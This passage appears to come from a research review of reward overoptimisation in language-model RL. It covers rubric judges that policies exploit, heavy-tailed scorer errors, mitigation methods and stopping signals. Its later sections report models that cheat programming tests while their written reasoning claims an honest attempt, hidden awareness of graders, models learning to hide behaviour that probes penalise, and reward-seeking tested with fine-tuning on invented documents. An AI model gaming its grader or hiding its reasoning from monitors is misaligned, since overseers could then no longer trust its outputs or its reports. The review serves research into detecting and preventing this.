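The scorer and its test result are the same in every row. For a general bound, let ε be the average absolute error over the outputs in the test data, and C the largest factor by which the policy writes any output more often than the data contain it. Then

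$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|e(x,y)|\;\le\;C\,\varepsilon$$

Without a limit on C, even a very small ε guarantees nothing about the optimised policy. A KL penalty limits C. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the data come from the starting policy, C is at most e^(1/β) for the ideal policy. But at β = 0.1 this bound is about 22,000, so even an average error of 0.001 gives no useful guarantee. This is a worst case, and it assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, which it may not do if the policy never samples the overrated outputs.

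Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao about reward models fitted to comparisons, where rewards are linear in known features. The fitted reward model approaches the true one as the data grow, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the reward model, which lowers the scores of outputs that the data contain little information about, succeeds as long as the data cover the right outputs.

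### When a KL penalty fails

In the example above, a strong enough KL penalty prevents the harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no penalty is strong enough to guarantee this if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises, so that very large values are rare but not negligible. In light-tailed distributions, such as the normal, that chance falls at least exponentially.

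The proof works by making the policy write a very high-scoring output very rarely. Suppose it writes outputs that score above t with probability 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average score, whatever t is. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{score}>t)}$$

and depends on how likely such scores were at the start. The table compares a heavy tail, in which the starting probability is 1/t³, with a light one, in which it is e^(−t).

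| Score level t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise its average reward by 10 while keeping nearly all its outputs the same, and the same argument works for any larger increase. If quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to its starting point cannot be much better than it was, so the huge reward reflects only error.

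The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished output, as it usually does for language models. It proves that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely move the policy a long way from its starting point. The theorem also does not apply to bounded rewards, such as a pass or fail from a test suite, a classifier's probability or the weighted share of rubric criteria met, which all lie between 0 and 1. Log-odds and comparison-trained scores are unbounded.

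The problem may also be absent from current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Writing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would take over 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out others with more extreme scores.

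### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

A policy can learn to exploit the judge that applies a rubric, even though rubric rewards are bounded. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. Three reference judges that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

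The team's main measure concerns criteria that the policy has just learned to satisfy, according to the judge used in training. Let N be 1 if that judge credits a criterion at one checkpoint and did not credit it at the previous one, 25 updates earlier. Let U be 1 if all three reference judges reject the criterion, and w its weight. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}$$

summed over the criteria for 300 test prompts. The first rows of the next table describe the judges before training, compared with the majority of the reference judges. Agreement and the two kinds of error add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the error figures are shares of all judgements, not false-positive and false-negative rates.

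| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrongly rejected, medicine | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Agreement, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrongly rejected, science | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| **Newly credited criteria that the panel rejects, medicine** | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
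| **Newly credited criteria that the panel rejects, science** | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the reference judges' scores levelled off. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250 and was 0.36 at update 450. The policy still scored higher than at the start, but almost two-thirds of its new credit was false. With the strong judge, the training reward and the reference score rose together. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave much the same pattern, so the effect isn't confined to small policies.

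Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may be judge noise. A noisy judge credits some criteria at one checkpoint and not at the next, and each reversal can count as new credit. Once real improvement slows, these reversals make up a larger share of the new credit, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge. But noise alone would not explain why the training reward kept rising, and HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, also show a real decline. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at update 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

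Some of the 15–21% rate for the strong judge may come from mistakes by the panel. On a separate set of answers with expert labels, the strong judge agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the individual reference judges did, all with F1 scores of around 80. The weak judge scored only a little lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, but was exploited far more.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort over 53,000 false credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training.

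### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare answers from before and after the medical run with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

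| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while under 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing every false or irrelevant thing an answer might say is much harder than listing facts it should include. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of rewarding criteria that they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalising criteria that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers also contained more false claims.

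A stronger judge still reduced the decline. In GPT-5.4's ratings alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even a judge that applies the rubric accurately can't correct a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. This also casts doubt on the HealthBench gains, since the trained policy's rubric score on those prompts rose while its overall rating without rubrics fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

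The size of the effect depends partly on how the team instructed the judges. For judging without a rubric, the team told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. People with a medical problem might value completeness more. The team also used no human raters in this comparison, did only one training run per setting, and did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would remove the effect.

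### Which error the policy exploits first

Judges have many weaknesses, and a policy does not find them all at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding a known bias to a rubric judge. Outputs with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, got a bonus of 0.5 on top of their ordinary score. The researchers recorded the bonus and the ordinary score separately, so they could see exactly when the policy began to pursue the bonus.

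Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four reward biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began between updates 68 and 478, and earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. One policy, rewarded for self-praise, scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bias. In the other two settings, the policy never exploited the bias. The researchers suggest that it produced the feature too rarely to learn that it increased the reward.

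Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. For each kind of bad output that a judge sometimes accepts, they multiply two numbers that a developer can measure before training:

$$\text{exposure}=P(\text{policy writes it})\times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

Suppose a policy writes one kind of bad output 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of those, while it writes another kind 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90%. The exposure, meaning the share of all outputs that are both bad in that way and accepted, is 1.2% for the first kind and 0.45% for the second. In a batch of 256 outputs, the first kind earns about three rewards and the second about one. The first kind should therefore spread sooner, although someone who tested only the judge would expect the second to.

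Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with seven different judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of output it exploited first had the highest exposure, but that kind had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and was the most common in only two. The policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three of that judge's runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted two of the planted outputs far more often.

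Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Accepted outputs were rarer there, so GRPO gave each one about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy problems. Exposure also predicts only the start of exploitation. Once one kind of bad output makes up most of each group, another kind can replace it if the policy still produces that kind and the judge accepts it more often.

The researchers had planted nearly all of these bad outputs by fine-tuning the policy on examples of 14 known kinds, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. Six smaller runs with only two kinds, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, gave the same result. Before planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers were of these kinds, and three control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 updates. The experiments are good evidence of which weakness a small policy exploits first, but weak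 evidence of how often exploitation arises naturally or what larger policies would find.

### Why random noise does less harm

These results seem to conflict with the finding that training tolerates considerable random error. The weak medical judge in Mahmoud's experiment was not especially inaccurate. If the reference judges rejected 70% of the criteria, as their early scores roughly suggest, its false-positive rate was about 15% and its false-negative rate about 23%, which gives a Youden's index of about 0.63. In the Python experiments with random flips, an index of 0.6 lowered the policy's score by less than a point.

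Unlike random flips, the judge's errors are systematic, so the policy can learn from them. A judge that gives credit for half-met criteria does so consistently, and the policy can write more answers that only half meet the criteria.

Theory supports this distinction. Under the formula at the start of this section, independent noise never makes quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues did observe such falls, and infer that some other kind of error caused them. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Random mistakes in the training labels also did limited harm in experiments by Aouad and colleagues. The gain still grew roughly with √log M when noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels.

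A scorer's errors can average zero without being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that is right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for mediocre outputs. Nearly all the highest scores then go to mediocre outputs that the noise happened to overrate, so selecting harder for high scores does not find excellent ones. A test that measures only the scorer's average error, whether overall or at each level of quality, would miss the problem.

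## Ways to keep a scorer reliable during training

Given enough training, a policy tends to learn to exploit its scorer's consistent mistakes. Alignment researchers disagree about how good a scorer must be to stay reliable. Some think it must be robust to any output that optimisation can find. Others think it only needs to be right about outputs like those the policy currently produces, provided that developers update it often enough.

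### Right everywhere or right nearby

Supporters of the local view start from the fact that developers deploy the policy, not the scorer. A reward model may give its top score to nonsense, but this does no harm if the policy never writes it. When the policy does begin to exploit an error, examples appear among the outputs that people judge next, and their judgements correct the scorer. After each round of correction, the policy can safely be optimised a little further. A fragile scorer therefore increases the number of labels that training needs, but doesn't make it fail. Supporters expect this number to fall, since larger models learn from fewer examples, and they rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy from moving far between rounds.

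Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximation that shows what a scorer has to get right locally:

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\big]$$

The left side is the change in an expert's average score after one small update of size η. The right side contains the advantages of the same output under the training scorer and under the expert's scores. The average covers only outputs the policy currently writes, so mistakes about other outputs don't affect it. If the average is positive, a small enough update should raise the expert's score.

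Defenders of the stricter view accept much of this, but doubt that corrections can arrive fast enough. In other areas of machine learning, training a model on inputs that fooled it makes it harder to fool but still leaves it vulnerable. The number of corrections needed depends heavily on how far each one generalises. If a scorer has 1,000 exploitable errors, cutting them to 10 would take 990 rounds of labels if each round removes one error, but only 44 if each removes a tenth of those that remain. These defenders also expect the demand for labels to grow, because training a model to outperform people at a task should take many more updates than bringing out abilities it already has.

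They also disagree about the harm a flawed scorer does before developers correct it. If a scorer rewards deception for a while, later training might remove the behaviour or might teach the policy to hide it better. Supporters of the local view reply that exploiting a reward model mostly produces useless text, which developers will notice early and have commercial reasons to fix.

Ye and Benton's experiments support both sides. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, a second copy of the same model scored them, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. When the scorer learned to reproduce the expert's written reviews and was periodically refreshed with new ones, the policy improved as much as it did when trained directly on the expert's scores. When the scorer learned only the expert's numerical scores, from the same volume of data, each refresh restored its agreement with the expert only briefly, and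 the expert's score for the policy began to fall within 200 updates. A scorer that is accurate on outputs like the current policy's is therefore enough only if it stays accurate until the next refresh.

One stricter proposal is a trial run. The developer trains the policy against the current scorer, collects judgements of the outputs, updates the scorer, then returns the policy to its earlier checkpoint and trains again. The final policy therefore never learns from the scorer errors that the trial exposed. This takes more labels and compute, but Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse, which is a good reason to return to the earlier checkpoint instead of continuing to train the same policy.

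### Discounting doubtful scores

Another approach keeps the scorer as it is and gives less weight to scores that look unreliable. The oldest version trains several reward models and penalises disagreement between them:

$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here r̄ is the average of the k scores and λ sets the size of the penalty. If three models all score an output at 5, its reward is 5. If they score another output at 9, 6 and 3, the average and the variance are both 6, so with λ = 0.5 the reward is 3.

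*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2023 papers on ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking when a larger reward model is used as the measure of true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a policy can still exploit a misleading feature if every member of the ensemble rewards it. For example, if three models all learned from the same data to favour long answers, padding will get a high score and no penalty.

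A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of possible ratings for each output. They use the median as the reward, and they set the width of the range on held-out data so that it contains the true rating about 90% of the time. The width then gives a noise variance n_i for each output, and the advantage becomes

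$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where s² is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise. An output with a very uncertain score gets a small first factor and has little influence.

In the paper's illustration, a padded answer scores 20 and a concise, helpful one scores 8, in a group of four answers with an average score of 9. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others, the method reduces the padded answer's advantage to about 0.40. But it also slightly lowers the helpful answer's advantage, to −0.22, because the group average still includes the inflated score.

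Pan and colleagues report results only for predicting ratings in existing datasets, though they state that the method reduces reward hacking. On the half of the test outputs with the lowest estimated uncertainty, the method explained 54.3% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best competing method and 35.7% for an ordinary model tested on a random half. They leave broader tests in online training to future work. They also warn that if a policy moves far from the data used to set the ranges, the uncertainty estimates may fail along with the scores.

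SignCert-PO, the method that Ono and colleagues propose, asks how easily an advantage could change sign, which would reverse the update. The final layer of a typical reward model computes r = w·h + b, where h is a list of features of the output and w holds their weights. With h̄ as the group's average features, the advantage before any rescaling is w·(h_j − h̄). Changing w by a distance of at most ε can change this by at most ε‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change in the weights that brings the advantage to zero is therefore

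$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

and SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Suppose two outputs both have an advantage of 0.6, but one lies at a distance of 2 from the average features and the other at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.06. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.4 and the second becomes −0.4. The method therefore reverses the most fragile updates as well as weakening others. It sets ε afresh for each batch so that a chosen share of the outputs falls below it.

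Ono and colleagues compared it with Dr. GRPO and with an ensemble of three reward models. The table gives the percentage of outputs that beat a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
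| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The gain is very large for the smallest policy, whose reward model was also the smallest, but Qwen2.5 1.5B shows no gain on summaries. In several other rows, the differences are within the variation between runs. The ensemble used smaller models to keep the total size equal, but larger ones did not improve its result for Pythia 1B on summaries.

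SignCert-PO adds almost no training time. An update with Pythia 1B took 7.47 seconds, compared with 7.54 for Dr. GRPO, and the method needs neither extra reward models nor the original preference data. It still needs a KL penalty, because quality collapsed with both methods when the penalty was very weak. It also requires access to the reward model's last layer, so it can't be applied to a test script or a judge behind an API. A bias that the reward model learned firmly, such as a strong preference for length, may well produce advantages that look robust.

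### Varying the criteria

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If opening every answer with a tidy list satisfies "well organised", every update on a prompt with that criterion reinforces the habit. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each update. All the outputs for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

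This doesn't change the advantages on average, apart from their scale, but it adds noise to some more than to others. Let d_k be an output's lead over its group on criterion k, multiplied by that criterion's weight. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then before GRPO's rescaling

$$\text{mean advantage}=(1-f)\sum_k d_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose one output leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.2 points on each of five criteria. At f = 0.5, both have a mean advantage of 0.5, but the standard deviation of the advantage is 0.5 for the first and 0.22 for the second. Training therefore gets a clearer signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

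The experiments trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on separate benchmarks. The table shows the highest score Claude gave the run without dropout, followed by each run's average score from Claude over updates 400 to 600.

| Subject and policy | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% | Late, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
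| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout nearly always helped late in training, by up to 7 points, and needed no extra calls to the judge. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8B policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without. The late average with dropout was still about 10 points below the best score without it, so a developer who could recognise that peak would do better to stop training there. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Each setting had only one run.

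Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If a rubric states the same requirement three times, independent dropout at 50% removes all three copies only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria as a group, which further improved Claude's scores for every model size in both subjects. The opposite strategy, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current outputs, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because it concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

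### Updating the scorer

Dropout varies the weight of criteria written before training. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrite some of the criteria as the policy changes. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, with eight scripts for each request. If all eight earn full marks on a criterion, that criterion has no effect on their advantages. GPT-5.4 then replaces up to three such criteria with checks for flaws it finds in the current scripts, and the judge rescores the same scripts before the update. The other criteria stay the same.

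In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the requested elements. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, while another scored zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

On 596 new requests, policies trained with evolving rubrics averaged 75.8 out of 100 over four runs, while those trained with fixed rubrics averaged 72.0, also over four runs. Asking for desirable qualities instead of flaws gave a smaller gain, to 74.0. Evolving the rubrics took 7.8% more API calls. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the results, which could favour the method, but Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from policies trained with evolving rubrics. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy had written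 them. Their majority votes favoured the evolving rubrics in 38 pairs and the fixed ones in 13.

The policy may stop meeting a criterion once it is removed. To check for this, Tian and colleagues applied the old criteria to new scripts at the end of training, and 90.4% still earned full marks. Updating the criteria also doesn't guarantee improvement. Two earlier methods for evolving rubrics, adapted to the same task, scored 71.6 and 70.4, slightly below their fixed counterparts.

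Ye and Benton update the scorer with expert reviews of the policy's latest outputs. In addition to the story task, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings. The table shows how much of that gain each method achieved and how many times fewer expert gradings it used.

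| How the scorer is updated | Stories: share of gain | Fewer gradings | Plans: share of gain | Fewer gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| A new rubric in its prompt | up to 35% | 50 times | about 35% | 30 times |
| Fine-tuning on small batches of reviews | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |

In the version with a new rubric, the expert grades about 100 outputs every 50 updates. When the expert's score falls, training pauses while the method collects reviews and revises the prompt. Most of the gain came before the second revision, and for plans the method did no better than an unchanged scorer. The fine-tuned version refreshes the scorer on a fixed schedule instead. With larger batches, it achieved the full gain on stories too, using a third of the gradings. A scorer trained on the written comments alone did as well as one that also saw the scores.

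Even the smallest fine-tuned version for stories started with 3,000 reviews and needed another 1,500 every 500 updates. If a person spent 15 minutes on each review, the first batch would take 750 hours. The expert was a model, so the experiments don't show whether human reviews, which may be shorter and less consistent, would train a scorer as well. Each method also had only one or two runs.

### Knowing when to stop

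Regular grading by a stronger judge can show when quality peaks, at some expense. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for rubric-based training, which they call the self-internalisation gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric C included in the prompt. The gap compares how probable each answer o is without the rubric and with it:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(o|x)-\log\pi_\theta(o|x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

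where |o| is the number of tokens. A gap of −0.3 means that each token is typically about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes when it can see the criteria. If it learns to satisfy a weak judge in some other way, the gap should stop closing.

Over the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the three reference judges' score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 updates of that score. In medical runs with the weak judge, the two peaked at the same update for policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, at updates 250 and 200 respectively. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at update 325 and the reference score at 400. Stopping at the gap's peak lowered the reference score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when following the training reward. Ignoring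 the gap would therefore have lowered the reference score only slightly in these runs, though the loss could be larger where quality falls steeply.

In both runs with weak judges, the quality of the rubric-guided answers held steady. If the gap had closed because those answers got worse, it would have been misleading. The reference judges scored the rubric-guided medical answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, about twice the policy's highest score without seeing the rubric.

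The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric itself rewards worse answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's medical answers to the trained model's.

### Which remedies keep the scorer fixed

Most of these remedies change how training uses the scorer and leave the scorer itself unchanged. Only evolving rubrics and expert feedback replace part of the scoring standard during training.

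| Remedy | Scorer during training | Who graded the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Fixed | Models |
| Uncertainty-aware rewards | Fixed | No trained policies reported |
| SignCert-PO | Fixed | Models |
| Rubric Dropout | Fixed judge and rubric, random selection of criteria | A model |
| Evolving rubrics | Changing criteria | Models, and people for 60 pairs |
| Expert feedback | Changing prompt or reward model | The model that played the expert |
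| Self-internalisation gap | Fixed | Models |

The last column shows why these results deserve limited confidence. In the SignCert-PO experiments, the model that graded the smaller policies had also labelled the reward model's training data. Ono and colleagues used the final graders to choose the settings for every method. These tests can show that a remedy keeps a policy close to one model's judgement, but people might judge the same policies differently.

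### Checks before and during a run

A developer who tests the scorer on the starting policy's outputs before training can also correlate the scorer's advantages with an independent grader's. Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 gradings to estimate this correlation clearly. Among the similarly made scorers they compared, those with higher correlations usually trained better policies, but the expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. If the scorer uses a rubric, it is also worth merging criteria that repeat the same requirement.

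During training, the independent grader should score new outputs on the same prompts every 20 to 50 updates, and the developer should save a checkpoint at each test. If grades vary between outputs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages of 100 outputs has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a fall of 2 points may be noise. If the average stays lower over several tests while the training reward rises, the developer has reason to return to the best checkpoint and update the scorer before training further.

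For rubric-based runs, the self-internalisation gap can serve as a check between these tests. Some grading should be done without the rubric to catch faults the criteria leave out. If the criteria change during the run, the old ones need occasional rechecking. People should also compare at least a small sample of outputs from before and after training. Sixty pairs were enough to show a clear preference in Tian and colleagues' study, though a smaller difference would take more pairs to detect.

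## Whether a reliable score gives an aligned model

Suppose a developer builds a scorer that stays accurate for a whole training run. To conclude that the trained policy will be aligned, the developer needs four premises:

1. The scorer expresses the right standard.
2. It applies that standard correctly to the outputs that training will produce.
3. Outputs show what matters about a policy.
4. A policy trained to score well acquires the values behind the score.

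The experiments on overoptimisation and exploited judges show that a scorer often becomes inaccurate during long runs unless developers keep checking and updating it. Even perfect accuracy would not establish the other premises.

### Whose standard the scorer applies

A scorer can be very accurate about a standard that many people would reject. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier applied one American magazine's idea of good conduct. A rubric reflects the standards of whoever wrote it, often another language model, and a constitution reflects those of the company that adopts it. In *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, an opinion article from a consultancy, Brinsa (2026) argues that a handful of private actors now decide what counts as success for advanced AI, largely out of public view.

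If the standard is written down, people can at least object to it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe training an OpenAI model on fifteen "beneficial traits". They chose the traits themselves, drawing on concerns in the alignment literature, and published the list. It includes truthfulness and corrigibility (staying open to correction), which few people would dispute, but also "anti-hierarchy governance" and "universalizable fairness", which sound like matters political philosophers disagree about. A reward model trained on 160,000 comparisons might encode equally debatable views that nobody stated.

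Openness of this kind has limits. A published constitution doesn't reveal how a judge interprets each clause.

Defenders of comparisons reply that comparisons at least sample many people, while a few employees can write a constitution. This is true of users' reactions, but less so of hired labellers, whom a company selects and instructs. Sampling many people also doesn't guarantee that the policy will reflect their range of views. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two answers. If both were equally likely at the start, the ideal policy writes the blunt one 2.3 times as often at β = 1, which matches the labellers' split. At β = 0.1 it writes the blunt one about 4,800 times as often, and the minority almost never gets the answer it prefers. A written rule, such as "match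 the tone the user seems to want", could serve both groups.

Choosing whom to consult is separate from deciding whether to write the standard down. A developer could ask a thousand people to vote on a constitution, or collect every comparison from ten employees. For legitimacy, whom the developer consults probably matters more than the format of the labels.

### What outputs leave out

A policy affects its reward only through its outputs on the training prompts. If two policies produce the same outputs with the same probabilities on those prompts, any scorer, however good, gives them the same average reward. The policies may still behave quite differently on other prompts.

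*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The scorer made no mistakes, so the developers needed levels with the coin in other places rather than a better scorer.

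Some outputs look right to any grader at the time of grading. A program may have a bug that appears only after a certain year, and the problems with a pension plan may take decades to show. Graders can find more of these problems with more time and better tools, but training requires a score right away.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a grader more to look at, but this reasoning isn't always faithful. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming tasks that let them cheat the tests. With a KL penalty, models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. A 32-billion-parameter model did this more often with β = 0.02 than with no penalty. One plausible reason is that the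 starting model would be very unlikely to write about cheating, so the penalty discourages it. The researchers suggest that such a mechanism might also contribute to unfaithful reasoning in commercial models.

Højmark and colleagues collect similar evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

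Testers can also miss serious problems. After an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment as severe as what it then found.

A developer could score a model's written reasoning and activations as well as its answers, but the model can learn to hide whatever the score penalises. This happened when researchers trained a model by passing gradients through a probe.

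### Reward-seeking in o3

A policy can score well because it does what its developers intended, or because it works out what the grader will reward and does that. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second reward-seeking. A policy can also learn habits that earn high rewards without representing the grader, but that isn't reward-seeking. An intent-following policy and a reward-seeking one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the team changed what the model believed about the grader.

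They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, that treated invented facts as true, and fine-tuned two copies of the model on them. One copy read that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. If R is the share of outputs that use the compact form, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants compact, users want loops})-R(\text{grader wants loops, users want compact})$$

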